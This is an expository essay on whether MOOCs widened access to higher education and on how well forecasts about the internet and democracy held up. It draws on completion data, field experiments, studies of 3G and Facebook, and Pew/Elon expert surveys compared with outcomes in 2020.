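| Development of learner's country | Enrolments, 2012–13 | Enrolments, 2017–18 | Certificates per 100, 2012–13 | Certificates per 100, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 205,955 | 954,426 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| High | 54,483 | 305,950 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
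| Medium | 74,395 | 401,982 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Low | 12,616 | 54,975 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

In the first year, learners in the least developed countries earned certificates at a slightly higher rate than learners in the richest. Five years later their rate was about a third as high. People in poor countries kept enrolling, but a growing share of certificates went to people in rich ones. Cost is probably part of the reason, because edX stopped issuing free certificates around the end of 2015. The early enthusiasts in poor countries may also have been unusually determined.

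### Whether completion is the right measure

The number of people who finished a MOOC can look small or large depending on the comparison. About 155,000 people signed up for edX's circuits course in 2012, and roughly 7,000 of them, less than 5%, passed. Agarwal said this was about as many students as would take the course at MIT in 40 years. Someone who drops out of a free online course doesn't take a place from another student, so a large number of dropouts does little harm by itself.

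Many people who enroll also never intend to finish. A commenter on Hill's article had joined courses only to download the texts and recordings for later, and compared this to getting a book. Koller and colleagues argued in 2013 that universities should judge retention against each student's intentions. The same objection applies to the 8% credit rate of the Massachusetts radio courses, although those students had at least paid a dollar and sent in their names.

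Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's data allow a partial test of this argument. In 2017–18, 3% of the people who opened a course completed it, compared with 15% of those who had said in a survey that they intended to finish and 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. Intention therefore explains a good deal of the low completion rate, but most people who intended to finish still didn't. The true rate among everyone who meant to finish is probably below 15%, because people who answer surveys tend to be keener than the rest. The rate for paying learners rose from 44% in 2013–14 to 56% in 2016–17 and then fell back, so six years of work on the courses brought no lasting improvement.

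Completion rates are a reasonable measure of the founders' promise to open higher education to people who lacked it, because employers and universities seldom give credit for half a course. Completion hardly matters for someone who watches four lectures on Roman architecture for pleasure.

### San José State

In January 2013 Udacity and San José State University in California began a pilot offering courses in remedial mathematics, algebra and introductory statistics. Students paid $150 for a course that carried college credit, so completion clearly mattered. The pilot deliberately enrolled people who might benefit most, including high-school pupils and university students who had already failed remedial mathematics.

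The first results were poor. Inside Higher Ed reported in July 2013 that no more than 51% of students had passed each of the three Udacity courses, while at least 74% had passed the ordinary versions on campus. The comparison is unfair to Udacity because many of its students had started further behind, though the pilot was meant for those students. The university suspended the courses for the autumn. Results improved greatly in a summer session, with 83% passing statistics, but about half of the summer students already had a degree.

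Researchers led by Robert Firmin studied the spring courses and found that effort, such as how many problems a student submitted, predicted passing better than anything else they measured. Many students didn't know about the help available to them. In November 2013 Thrun told the magazine Fast Company that Udacity had a "lousy product" and that the medium did not suit students with many other difficulties in their lives. The company turned to training for people with jobs.

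The same university had much better results when it used online material in an ordinary class. Its engineering students watched lectures from edX's circuits course at home and worked on problems with a teacher in class. The failure rate fell from around 40% to 4%, Agarwal said in Campus Technology's *edX CEO* (2014). As head of edX, he had an interest in the result, and students were not randomly assigned to the two versions. Still, a fall of that size is hard to dismiss, and it fits the pattern of the Wisconsin radio lessons and the Mexican telesecundarias, where a classroom teacher worked with the broadcasts.

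### Cheap prompts for 250 courses

Teachers are expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to keep online students from dropping out. MOOC founders had expected to find such methods in the data their courses collected. Koller said in her TED talk that every click and quiz answer would add to a vast store of data on how people learn. A lecture that MIT OpenCourseWare published in 2024 lists a new data-driven science of learning among MOOC enthusiasts' big bets.

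One promising method was to ask students, before a course began, to write down when and how they would do the work. In earlier, smaller trials, this had raised completion by as much as 29% among some groups. Between 2016 and 2019, René Kizilcec of Cornell, Justin Reich of MIT and colleagues tested it along with four similar prompts. One asked students to choose a person who would hold them to account, and another asked them to write about how finishing the course fitted their values. The researchers randomly assigned 269,169 students in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford to different prompts or to none.

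Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* reports that none of the five prompts significantly raised completion overall. Planning made students more active, but only for a week or two. Writing about values slightly helped students in less developed countries, but only in courses where they had been much less likely to finish than students in richer countries. In some other courses it did harm. When the researchers used machine learning to choose the best prompt for each student, it worked no better than choosing at random.

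In Young (2020), *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, Reich said he had expected the study to take six to nine months and make the team "heroes." The earlier trials were real experiments with encouraging results, so the large study is a warning that a method can work well in a few courses and do almost nothing across hundreds.

### Georgia Tech's master's degree

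The strongest evidence that online courses opened higher education to new people comes from a programme that charges tuition and restricts admission. In January 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology began an online master's degree in computer science, built with Udacity and money from the telephone company AT&T. It cost about $7,000, compared with about $45,000 for out-of-state students on campus. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree, and graduates received the same qualification as campus students.

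Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais used an admissions cutoff to examine whether these students would have studied anyway. They could not simply compare people who enrolled with people who didn't, because people who enrol are more eager to study. The university had limited room in its first class, so staff read applications in order of undergraduate grades, from the highest down, and stopped making immediate offers once they had accepted about 500 people. This put the cutoff at a grade average of 3.26, which no applicant could have known in advance. Someone with an average of 3.27 is much like someone with 3.25, so a sudden difference at the cutoff in how many went on to study would show the effect of the offer.

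Applicants just above the cutoff were much more likely to be studying for any degree afterwards than those just below it, who rarely enrolled anywhere else. So the programme was mostly not taking students from other universities. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (2019) estimated that the programme would increase the annual number of Americans earning a master's degree in computer science by about 7%. More than 10,000 people had graduated from it by 2024.

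The programme extended access to education, and it is much better evidence of wider access than millions of registrations. The people who gained were typically employed graduates in their thirties, many of whom could not have left work to study on a campus. The programme narrowed the gap between them and people who could afford to take two years off. But it did nothing directly for people without a first degree, and it may have widened the gap between them and graduates by making graduates better qualified.

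### What the companies sell now

The platforms shifted toward paying customers. Coursera and Udacity put some of their free material behind paywalls, and edX announced in May 2018 that it would start to do the same. In November, Times Higher Education's *EdX holds firm to education mission despite siren calls of profit* (2018) reported that edX had refused to charge all its users because this would conflict with its mission. A month later, edX announced further limits on free access. By then all the main platforms were helping universities sell online master's degrees, such as a $22,000 business degree from the University of Illinois. These degrees are cheap by American standards, but they do not offer a free education to a billion people.

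Agarwal and Bharat Anand, who oversaw Harvard's online courses, both thought critics were judging too soon. In Harvard Magazine's *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?*, Anand agreed that free or better material would not transform education on its own, but he expected new formats to reach people the first MOOCs had lost. Agarwal said seven years was a very short time to judge a technology. He also cited a survey in which 90% of learners in certificate programmes said the programme had advanced their careers. The survey is weak evidence, because people who take professional courses are often about to change jobs or be promoted anyway.

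The industry has since moved further towards job training. In 2021 Harvard and MIT sold edX for $800 million to 2U, a company that runs online degrees for universities. 2U went through bankruptcy in 2024, and its page *Anant Agarwal* describes edX as a "free-to-degree" marketplace. The consulting firm Accenture bought Udacity in 2024 to train its clients' workers. In December 2025 Coursera agreed to merge with Udemy, which sells courses in workplace skills. The two companies presented the deal as a way to prepare workers for AI.

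Coursera is now the largest of the original platforms. It reported revenue of about $695 million in 2024. More than half came from individuals, many of them paying for job certificates, about a third from employers, universities and governments, and less than a tenth from degrees. It had about 168 million registered learners at the end of that year and about 190 million by the autumn of 2025, with the most in India and the United States. Tens of millions of Indians have accounts, a much wider reach than Harvard and MIT's own courses ever had. But these totals include everyone who has ever signed up, and revenue in 2024 came to only about $4 per registered learner, so most were probably using free material or not using the site at all.

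## The internet and democracy

Radio and television let a few people speak to millions, so their political effects depended heavily on who those people were. The internet appeared to solve this problem because anyone with a connection could publish. People who expected it to help democracy claimed, often all at once, that it would weaken dictatorships, give ordinary people an equal voice and improve public debate. One of these claims could come true without the others. For example, millions of new people might join a public argument without making it more accurate.

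### Forecasters and doubters

On 21 March 1994, US Vice President Al Gore asked the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to help build a worldwide network of networks. Speaking in Buenos Aires, he forecast that it would bring both an equal voice and better debate. He promised a "global conversation, in which everyone who wants can have his or her say," and foresaw "a new Athenian Age of democracy" (Gore 1994, *Remarks prepared for delivery by U.S. Vice President Al Gore*).

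Gore explained this by comparing democracy to parallel computing. Old computers sent every problem through one processor, while newer ones split a problem among thousands of small processors and assembled the answers. He said democracy similarly relies on citizens who have the information they need and combine their conclusions by voting. But citizens, unlike those processors, may be working on different problems and may have reasons to mislead each other. Gore was more careful about access. He pointed out that the 24 mostly rich countries of the OECD had 16% of the world's people and 90% of its mobile phone subscribers, and he wanted the network to be affordable for people at every income level.

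The hope for better debate was older than the public internet. J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT who helped start the network that grew into the internet, predicted in 1979 that home computers would help the average citizen become "informed about, and interested in, and involved in, the process of government." Gibson, a professor at Wheaton College, traced the history of this hope for the Hedgehog Review and found that people revived it for blogs in the early 2000s and again for social media.

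John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, predicted that governments would fail to censor the internet. He wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) on 8 February 1996 in response to a new American law against indecency online. He told governments that they had no authority in cyberspace, where anyone would be able to speak "without fear of being coerced into silence or conformity." He accused China, Russia and Singapore, as well as Germany, France, Italy and the United States, of putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace." He wrote that these might work "for a small time," but not once digital media covered the world.

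President Bill Clinton applied the same idea to China on 8 March 2000, when he wanted Congress to grant the country permanent normal trading status as it joined the World Trade Organization. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) said, "In the new century, liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem." He compared the Chinese government's crackdown on the internet to trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

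Clinton also said that joining the WTO did not guarantee political reform, though people who quote his Jell-O joke seldom mention it. A week before the joke, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered, "Of course we don't." But on 8 March he also told his audience that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand," which is hard to reconcile with that caution. The confident prediction was more useful to him because he was trying to pass a trade bill.

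The writer Howard Rheingold hoped that discussion among citizens "could grow into the real basis for a possible electronic democracy," according to Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*. But he gave the last chapter of his 1993 book, *The Virtual Community*, to the opposing case, and he asked why anyone should trust these claims more than the similar ones people had made for steam, electricity and television.

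Rheingold's main example was Prodigy, an online service on which IBM and Sears had reportedly spent $1 billion. Prodigy sold advertisers access to its roughly one million users and paid staff to read public messages and delete offensive ones. The deletions stopped an outbreak of anti-Semitic abuse but also kept users from openly discussing Prodigy's policies. When users moved the discussion to free email, the company began charging 25 cents for each message after the first thirty a month. Rheingold feared that a few large companies could one day run the whole network this way. He also warned that governments and companies could piece together the digital trails people leave when they shop, travel and write to each other.

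Clinton's claim that American technology companies would unleash "forces that no totalitarian operation can control" in China also had doubters. The Japan Times' *Who's afraid of the WTO?* (2001) mocked it by pointing out that Cuba had joined the WTO in 1995, implying that membership had not loosened Fidel Castro's hold on power.

### Uprisings and censors

The Arab uprisings seemed to prove Clinton and Barlow right. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, and a phone video spread through social media. The satellite channel Al Jazeera broadcast more footage that Tunisians had filmed and posted on Facebook. Within a month the president had fled, and protests soon spread to Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Syria. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) compares Bouazizi with Abdesslem Trimech, another vendor, who had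 set himself on fire a few months earlier and whose death had no political consequences, presumably because nobody filmed it.

The two deaths may have differed in other ways. Egypt also shows that an uprising could continue without the internet. The government shut down almost all access for five days in late January 2011, but the crowds kept growing, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) found no study that measured the causal effect of digital media on political participation in the authoritarian countries of Africa or the Middle East.

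Evidence from elsewhere suggests that phones and social media help people organize. Guriev and colleagues cite a study by Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei, who found that basic mobile phones made protests during economic downturns more common across Africa between 1998 and 2012. In Russia, the social network VK also increased protests, but it increased support for the government too.

The Arab Spring protests were not enough to create lasting democracies. Egypt's army took power in 2013, and Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. Tunisia did become a democracy, but in 2021 its president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. Social media can help gather a crowd within hours, but that does little to build parties and courts or persuade an army to obey an elected government.

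Clinton correctly predicted that internet access would spread in China, but he was wrong about its political effects. He expected more than 20 million internet addresses by the end of 2000, and China now has more than a billion internet users. The Communist Party remains in power. It blocks many foreign sites and makes Chinese companies delete forbidden material from their own. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that they had collected millions of Chinese posts before censors could reach them, then checked which were removed. The censors left up much harsh criticism of officials but removed posts that might bring people together in the streets. This lets the party hear complaints while making protest harder.

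In his joke, Clinton assumed that censorship fails if people can get around it. People in China can buy software that does this, but most don't bother. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, but access alone made almost no difference to how much politically sensitive news they read. When the researchers also rewarded students for a few months for answering quizzes about foreign news, many started reading it and continued after the rewards stopped. They also became more critical of the government.

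The warning about surveillance was sound too. In a 2021 article, the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. He reported that the counties afterward arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. He argues that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

Other governments have copied parts of this approach. By 2018 Egypt, Iran and Russia were blocking social media or messaging apps, and Russia banned most foreign platforms after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Freedom House, an American group that monitors civil liberties, reported in 2025 that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. Barlow had begun to reconsider his optimism much earlier. When asked about it in 2004, he replied that "we all get older and smarter," according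 to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015).

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The best test of the internet's effect on governments covers 116 countries. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to let people browse freely and share videos on a phone. Worldwide, mobile broadband subscriptions rose from 4 per hundred people in 2007 to 75 in 2020, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021).

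Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya used surveys from 2008 to 2017 in which Gallup asked 840,537 people whether they had confidence in their national government, courts and elections, and whether corruption was widespread in government. They combined the answers with maps of 3G coverage in each square kilometre to examine whether opinion changed more in regions where coverage grew quickly than in regions where it grew slowly. Gentzkow had compared American cities in a similar way to measure how television reduced turnout.

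In the average region, 39% of the population gained 3G coverage over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. If the effect is proportional, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6.4 points (2.5 ÷ 0.39). The share of people who thought their government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points.

Several checks support the conclusion that 3G caused the change. Confidence was not already falling before the networks arrived, and 2G phones, which could do little more than call and text, had no such effect. 3G also did not change people's confidence in the local police, whom they could judge without going online. The researchers also used lightning to estimate the effect, because it damages equipment and so delays new networks, especially in poor countries. In poorer countries, this estimate was about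 two and a half times as large as the one from the ordinary comparison, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Where governments heavily censored the internet, people still got online when 3G arrived, but their opinion of the government did not change. The effect was largest where the state controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone. These results support Barlow's claim that free information would weaken governments, but contradict his claim that governments could not keep it out.

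Governments did not start censoring at random, which weakens the comparison. People in heavily censored countries may also be more afraid to criticize their leaders to a pollster, which could hide a real loss of confidence. Guriev and colleagues considered whether governments that censor the internet are more sophisticated, but found no link between censorship and the education or former occupations of political leaders.

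Some of the lost confidence was deserved. When corruption scandals broke, people in regions with 3G became more likely to call their government corrupt than people in regions without it. In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. The effects were stronger among rural, poorer and less educated people, who probably had fewer other sources of political news.

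But 3G weakened elected governments as well. In 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, the growth of coverage over a decade reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. (The gains need not equal the governing parties' loss, because other parties lost votes too and some populists were already in government.) Turnout fell by about 2 points.

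Exposing corruption does not seem to fully explain populists' gains, because the Greens and other mainstream opposition parties did not benefit. A FREE Policy Briefs summary of the study suggests that populists have simpler messages, which suit social media, and that some of them spread falsehoods there. The study could not test how much false stories contributed. Governing parties lost votes even when they were populist, so part of the effect may be that mobile internet hurts whoever is in power.

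### Who gets heard

Gore's promise that everyone could have a say is partly a forecast about access. Most people in the world now have internet access, though many of the poorest still don't. Discussing forecasters who called the internet "the great equalizer," the political theorist Levine noted that early critics focused on this "digital divide." But closing the divide would not give everyone an equal voice, because people have limited time to read and watch.

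In *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Hindman found that only about 0.12% of Americans' visits to websites went to political sites, while about 10% went to pornography. Of the huge number of people who wrote political blogs, only a few dozen had as many readers as a typical college newspaper. These bloggers were mostly white men with degrees from elite universities, much like newspaper columnists.

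Links and search engines help to explain the concentration. A site that many others link to appears higher in search results, which brings it more visitors and then more links. In a later book, *The Internet Trap* (2018), Hindman argued that larger sites can also afford faster pages, more frequent updates and constant testing, which keep visitors coming back. Small advantages compound. If one site's audience grows 1% a month faster than an equally large rival's, it will be twice as large as the rival's after about six years.

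Local news did especially badly online. Hindman studied the 100 largest American media markets in 2010 and found 1,074 local news sites, only 17 of which did not belong to a newspaper or broadcaster. All 1,074 together received less than half of one per cent of page views. Television had earlier drawn Americans away from newspapers that covered local candidates, and the web did little to replace that coverage.

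In Britain, Alessandro Gavazza, Mattia Nardotto and Tommaso Valletti similarly found that broadband lowered turnout in local elections, most of all among younger and less educated people. Councils in areas with more broadband also seemed to spend less on services for less educated voters. Radio had the opposite effect in the 1930s, when American governors sent more relief money to counties with more listeners. Early broadband carried mostly entertainment, and it may have reduced the political influence of the people who most needed it.

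Hindman's figures for blogs date from before most people used social media. Since then, a stranger's video or a phrase like #MeToo has sometimes reached more people than any newspaper, and Europe's populists have won votes without much help from established media. The web has therefore given outsiders more chances to be heard, but those chances depend heavily on the software that ranks posts, which a few companies control. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out that platforms create little content themselves but have great power over what gets attention. Rheingold feared something similar when he wrote about Prodigy, though today's companies are far larger.

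### The quality of public debate

Licklider and Gore expected people with better information to take part more and argue better. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues looked for every large quantitative study relevant to such expectations published by September 2021. They kept 474 of the 3,509 articles their search returned and added 22 from earlier reviews, for a total of 496. They recorded 354 associations between digital media use and the ten most-studied outcomes, and judged whether each association was good or bad for democracy.

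| Outcome | What most studies found where people used digital media more |
|---|---|
| Political participation | More |
| Political knowledge | More, but with many exceptions |
| Variety of news people see | More, but with many exceptions |
| Willingness to express political opinions | Mixed |
| Trust in institutions | Less |
| Polarization, populism and hate | More |
| Exposure to misinformation | More |
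| Contact mainly with like-minded people | More, but less consistently |

So people took part more, as the forecasters had hoped, but they did not argue better. That participation ranged from sharing a political post to protesting against a dictator, which take very different amounts of courage and effort. The results suggest that people see a wider range of news while mixing mostly with people who agree with them. Both can be true, since someone may read an opponent's article only because a friend posted it to mock it.

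Most of the favourable results came from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while the unfavourable ones came mainly from Europe and the United States. A loss of trust may make it harder for an elected government to do its work in an established democracy, but in a dictatorship it may be a first step towards something better. The reviewers therefore did not score falling trust in dictatorships as good or bad. They also warned that there were few studies from authoritarian countries.

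The review records the direction of each result but not its size, because the studies measured too many different things for the sizes to be combined. A tiny increase in polarization therefore counts as much as a large one. The favourable evidence also looks weaker in studies that shared their data. For outcomes such as participation, knowledge and trust, 58% of the clear associations in these studies were favourable (19 out of 33), compared with 76% in studies that did not share their data (103 out of 136).

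Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025) checked the review in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"* and found a few minor coding errors that did not affect the main results. They also screened 2,567 newer papers, published up to 23 March 2024, and the 110 that met the original criteria showed the same pattern. The original reviewers' institute announced these results under the headline *The evidence is piling up* and added that digital media "threatens democracy."

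More studies of the same kind cannot settle whether digital media caused the harm, because most are correlational. They show, for example, that people who use digital media more are also more polarized, but not which came first. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half are strong partisans, and social media has no effect on anyone's opinions. Strong partisans enjoy political arguments, so 60% of them use social media heavily, compared with 30% of the others. That makes 45 heavy users, 30 of whom (67%) are strong partisans. Among the 55 light users, only 20 (36%) are. A survey of this group would find a strong link between social media use and partisanship that social media did not cause.

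Researchers can adjust for age, education and other factors they have measured, but never for every factor. When the replication came out, Lisa Oswald, who co-led the original review, said the "correlative evidence is mounting" but the most urgent question was still "What causes what?"

Only 24 of the 496 articles offered causal evidence, and their findings mostly matched those of the rest. One found that social media increased hate crimes in Russia, but only where nationalist feeling was already strong. Nazi radio had likewise stirred up anti-Semitism mainly in towns with a long history of it. The evidence on polarization was less consistent. In one field experiment, seeing opposing views on Twitter made people more polarized, but in another, seeing news from opposing outlets on Facebook made people dislike the other side less.

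Better information may also change votes less than Licklider hoped. In an online experiment in France, researchers randomly assigned people to read misleading claims by a populist politician, with or without a correction. The claims were highly persuasive, and the correction improved people's knowledge of the facts but did not change how they planned to vote. Requiring an extra click to confirm sharing a claim greatly reduced sharing, so website design can slow the spread of falsehoods even when corrections do not change voting plans.

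### Switching off Facebook

Researchers had a rare chance to run experiments on social media platforms during the 2020 US election, when Facebook, now Meta, worked with outside academics on a series of studies. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* summarizes them. In the simplest one, Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) recruited about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users and randomly chose some to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election.

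*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports that leaving the platforms had effects close to zero on polarization, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. This is evidence against the claim that social media was driving Americans apart, because people who left should then have become at least a little less hostile to the other party. The study was large enough to detect quite small changes, so its results are much more informative than a failure to find an effect in a small sample.

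People who left Facebook took part in politics less, mainly because they no longer did so online. They also seemed to know less about the news in general, though they may have believed fewer false stories. So Facebook probably informed its users a little, as the optimists had hoped, while also misinforming them.

Other teams changed people's feeds for three months. One replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with posts in chronological order. People spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. A second team removed reshared posts, which reduced how much political news people saw and how much they knew about it, but did not make them less polarized. Another team cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on polarization.

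In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied political ads, which many people blamed for manipulating voters. They removed the ads for six weeks before the same election from the feeds of randomly chosen users in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on Facebook advertising* (2025), reports "no detectable effects" on knowledge, polarization or participation. Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so the ads probably reached few people whose minds they could change.

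Together these experiments are strong evidence that a few weeks of Facebook's feed or ads do not transform American voters' opinions. They do not show that social media is harmless everywhere. In an earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, four weeks without Facebook made people's views on political issues somewhat less polarized. In 2024 researchers used a browser extension to reorder users' feeds on X, formerly Twitter. People who saw fewer hostile and anti-democratic posts for about ten days felt slightly warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt slightly colder.

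Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the ordinary feed in some of the experiments may have been milder than usual. A more basic limitation is that each experiment changed the feeds of only a small share of users. A person who quits Facebook still lives among politicians who write speeches to spread on it, journalists who report what happens there, and friends who repeat what they have read. If social media changed American politics mainly through these other people, it would have affected both those who quit and those who stayed, and comparing the two groups could not reveal the effect. Guriev and colleagues compared whole regions over several years, which captures more of these indirect effects and may be one reason they found larger effects.

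## Expert forecasts for 2020, checked in 2020

Famous quotations such as Clinton's Jell-O joke are a poor guide to how often forecasters were right, because people mostly repeat the failures. Surveys by Elon University and the Pew Research Center are a fairer guide, because they published the wording of each forecast and the share of experts who agreed with it years before anyone could know the outcome. The four surveys, conducted between 2005 and 2011, asked hundreds of internet experts what the world would be like in 2020. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) compared eight of the forecasts with what had happened.

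### The surveys and the eight forecasts

Anderson and Rainie (2006), in *The Future of the Internet II*, put seven scenarios to 742 people. The later surveys had between 895 and 1,196 respondents, and the four surveys together covered 33 scenarios. The organizers found many of the experts by searching publications from the early 1990s for people who had made predictions about the internet. They also invited members of technical bodies such as the Internet Society, and some experts invited colleagues. More than half of the 742 had been online before 1993, and about three-quarters lived in North America.

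In the first two surveys, people agreed or disagreed with a single scenario. From 2009 on, they chose between two opposing statements, so for those years the fourth column below gives the share who chose the opposite one.

| Forecast for 2020 | Survey | Agreed | Disagreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap mobile access for anyone, anywhere | 2005–06 | 56% | 43% | Coverage nearly universal, prices very uneven |
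| English displaces some languages online | 2005–06 | 42% | 57% | English still leads, but many other languages are in wide use |
| Virtual reality makes most people in tech-savvy places more productive, and many become addicted | 2005–06 | 56% | 39% | Did not happen |
| Much greater social tolerance, thanks largely to the internet | 2007–08 | 32% | 56% | No clear advance |
| Work and personal time merge, to people's benefit | 2007–08 | 56% | 29% | They merged for many office workers; benefit unclear |
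| The internet makes people smarter | 2009–10 | 81% | 16% | No agreed measure |
| Institutions become much more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% | 26% | Mixed |
| Tech firms face penalties for helping dictators block protesters online | 2011 | 51% | 39% | Mostly did not happen |

### Learning and civic life

The forecast with the most support was that with more information people would "become smarter and make better choices." It was a reply to the writer Nicholas Carr, who had asked in The Atlantic whether Google was making people stupid. The trade magazine eWeek reported that 81% of the 371 experts who regularly took part agreed with the forecast. Among all 895 respondents, 76% agreed, according to Pew Research Center's *Future of the Internet IV*.

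Vogels and colleagues gave no verdict on this forecast, but they cited a 2019 review that found signs of harm to people's attention and some support for the idea that the internet lets people go beyond what they have learned. The forecast would have been hard to score anyway, because it treated being smarter and making better choices as one outcome and set no test for either. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued against Carr in 2009, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He said that whether or not Google was making people stupid, the internet certainly seemed to be making them angry.

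The forecast about institutions has a similar problem. Vogels and colleagues reported that governments had become more responsive in most countries by 2019, but that most Americans doubted whether their elected officials responded to them. Neither finding shows what online cooperation contributed. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who had helped launch one of the first massive online courses, had gone further than the survey and expected people to be well on the way to governing and educating themselves by 2020. Ten years later he admitted that change had been surprisingly slow, and asked for another ten years. He still hadn't built an online calculator he had proposed in 2001, which would let every Canadian draft the federal budget.

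Most experts were right to doubt that the internet would bring a great advance in tolerance. Matt Gallivan, a research analyst at National Public Radio, wrote in Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008), "People are people are people. And people are terrible." Unusually, this scenario included specific measures of tolerance, including violence, sectarian strife and hate crimes. Vogels and colleagues didn't report trends in any of them, although FBI figures published a month earlier showed more hate crimes in the United States in 2019 than in any year since 2008. They cited instead the number of active hate groups and research on how YouTube steered viewers towards extreme videos. Tolerance grew in some respects. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had correctly predicted more polarization, noted how quickly Americans had accepted gay marriage.

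The 51% recorded as expecting technology firms to protect users is the least reliable of the eight figures. The statement they chose said that firms based in democracies would be "expected to abide by a set of norms" for protecting citizens from their own governments, and that firms would face consequences abroad for helping to silence protesters. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Corporate Responsibility* reports that many who chose it wrote that this was their hope more than their prediction, and that a significant number actually expected the opposite. The share who expected firms to protect users was therefore probably below half. (Vogels and colleagues put the share choosing the opposite statement at 34%, but the original report gives 39%.) By 2019 governments were shutting down the internet more than 200 times a year, and some social media companies had helped governments censor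 their critics.

The clearest forecast about learning, which is not among the eight, comes from Elon University's *The 2012 Survey* (2012). In the autumn of 2011, just as MOOCs were first attracting attention, 60% of its 1,021 respondents agreed that higher education would be "quite different" by 2020, with mass distance learning, classes that were partly online and graduation requirements tailored to each student. Another 39% expected most universities still to rely on lectures and attendance on campus. The minority's forecast was closer in the autumn of 2019, when only a little over a third of American students were taking even one course online. By April 2020 the pandemic had closed campuses and nearly everyone was studying by video, but the majority can't take much credit for that, and graduation requirements had hardly changed. Some respondents also predicted that teaching in person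 would become a privilege of the rich.

### Mobile phones and languages

The forecast of cheap mobile access is much easier to check because international agencies track coverage, prices and users. By 2020, about 93% of the world's people lived within reach of a 3G network or better, close to what 56% of the experts had expected in 2006, before the first iPhone. The scenario also included an "extremely low cost," but a gigabyte of data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe, compared with 88 cents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Internet use also lagged behind coverage, with only 53.6% of people online in 2019.

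Elon and Pew's 2008 survey included a more accurate forecast about internet access, which Vogels and colleagues left out. In that survey, 77% of experts agreed that the mobile phone would be the main way most people in the world went online, as it now is. In the same scenario, the "bottom" three-quarters of the world's population would make up at least half of all internet users, up from 30% in 2007. That must have come true, because 53.6% of the world's population was online in 2019. Even if everyone in the top quarter was online, they made up at most 47% of users (25 ÷ 53.6), which leaves at least 53% for everyone else.

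The experts also did fairly well on language. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT who helped design the internet, had expected local languages to spread online. He later explained that it is easier for a thousand entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. English was still the language of about 61% of websites in 2020, and Russian was second at 9%. But the number of websites is a poor measure of which languages people use, because it counts a neglected page the same as a Chinese service with hundreds of millions of users. In some poorer countries, people who couldn't read English still had trouble using their phones.

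### Were experts better at predicting access?

In 2008 Lee Rainie of Pew said the experts were "quite sure" that the internet and mobile phones would keep advancing, but not at all sure that people would make the same kind of progress. This suggests that experts might predict access well and social effects badly, though the eight forecasts only slightly support that idea. Experts did well on mobile coverage, but most were wrong about virtual reality. They also wrongly expected most well-equipped users to spend part of each day in virtual worlds or augmented reality. On social effects, they were rightly sceptical about tolerance and probably too hopeful about institutions.

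Eight forecasts would be too few to judge forecasting skill even if every outcome were clear. Someone guessing each one by coin toss would get six or more right about one time in seven. Only one of the eight is mainly about access. Adding the 2008 forecast about phones makes two, and someone tossing a coin would get both right one time in four.

The majorities were also small. Bradner (2006), a network engineer, pointed out that respondents split roughly evenly on most of the 2006 scenarios, and he did not think the differences supported many conclusions. People counted as agreeing whether they were almost certain or barely persuaded. So 56% agreement does not mean that the experts gave a forecast a 56% chance of coming true, and nobody can check whether they were overconfident.

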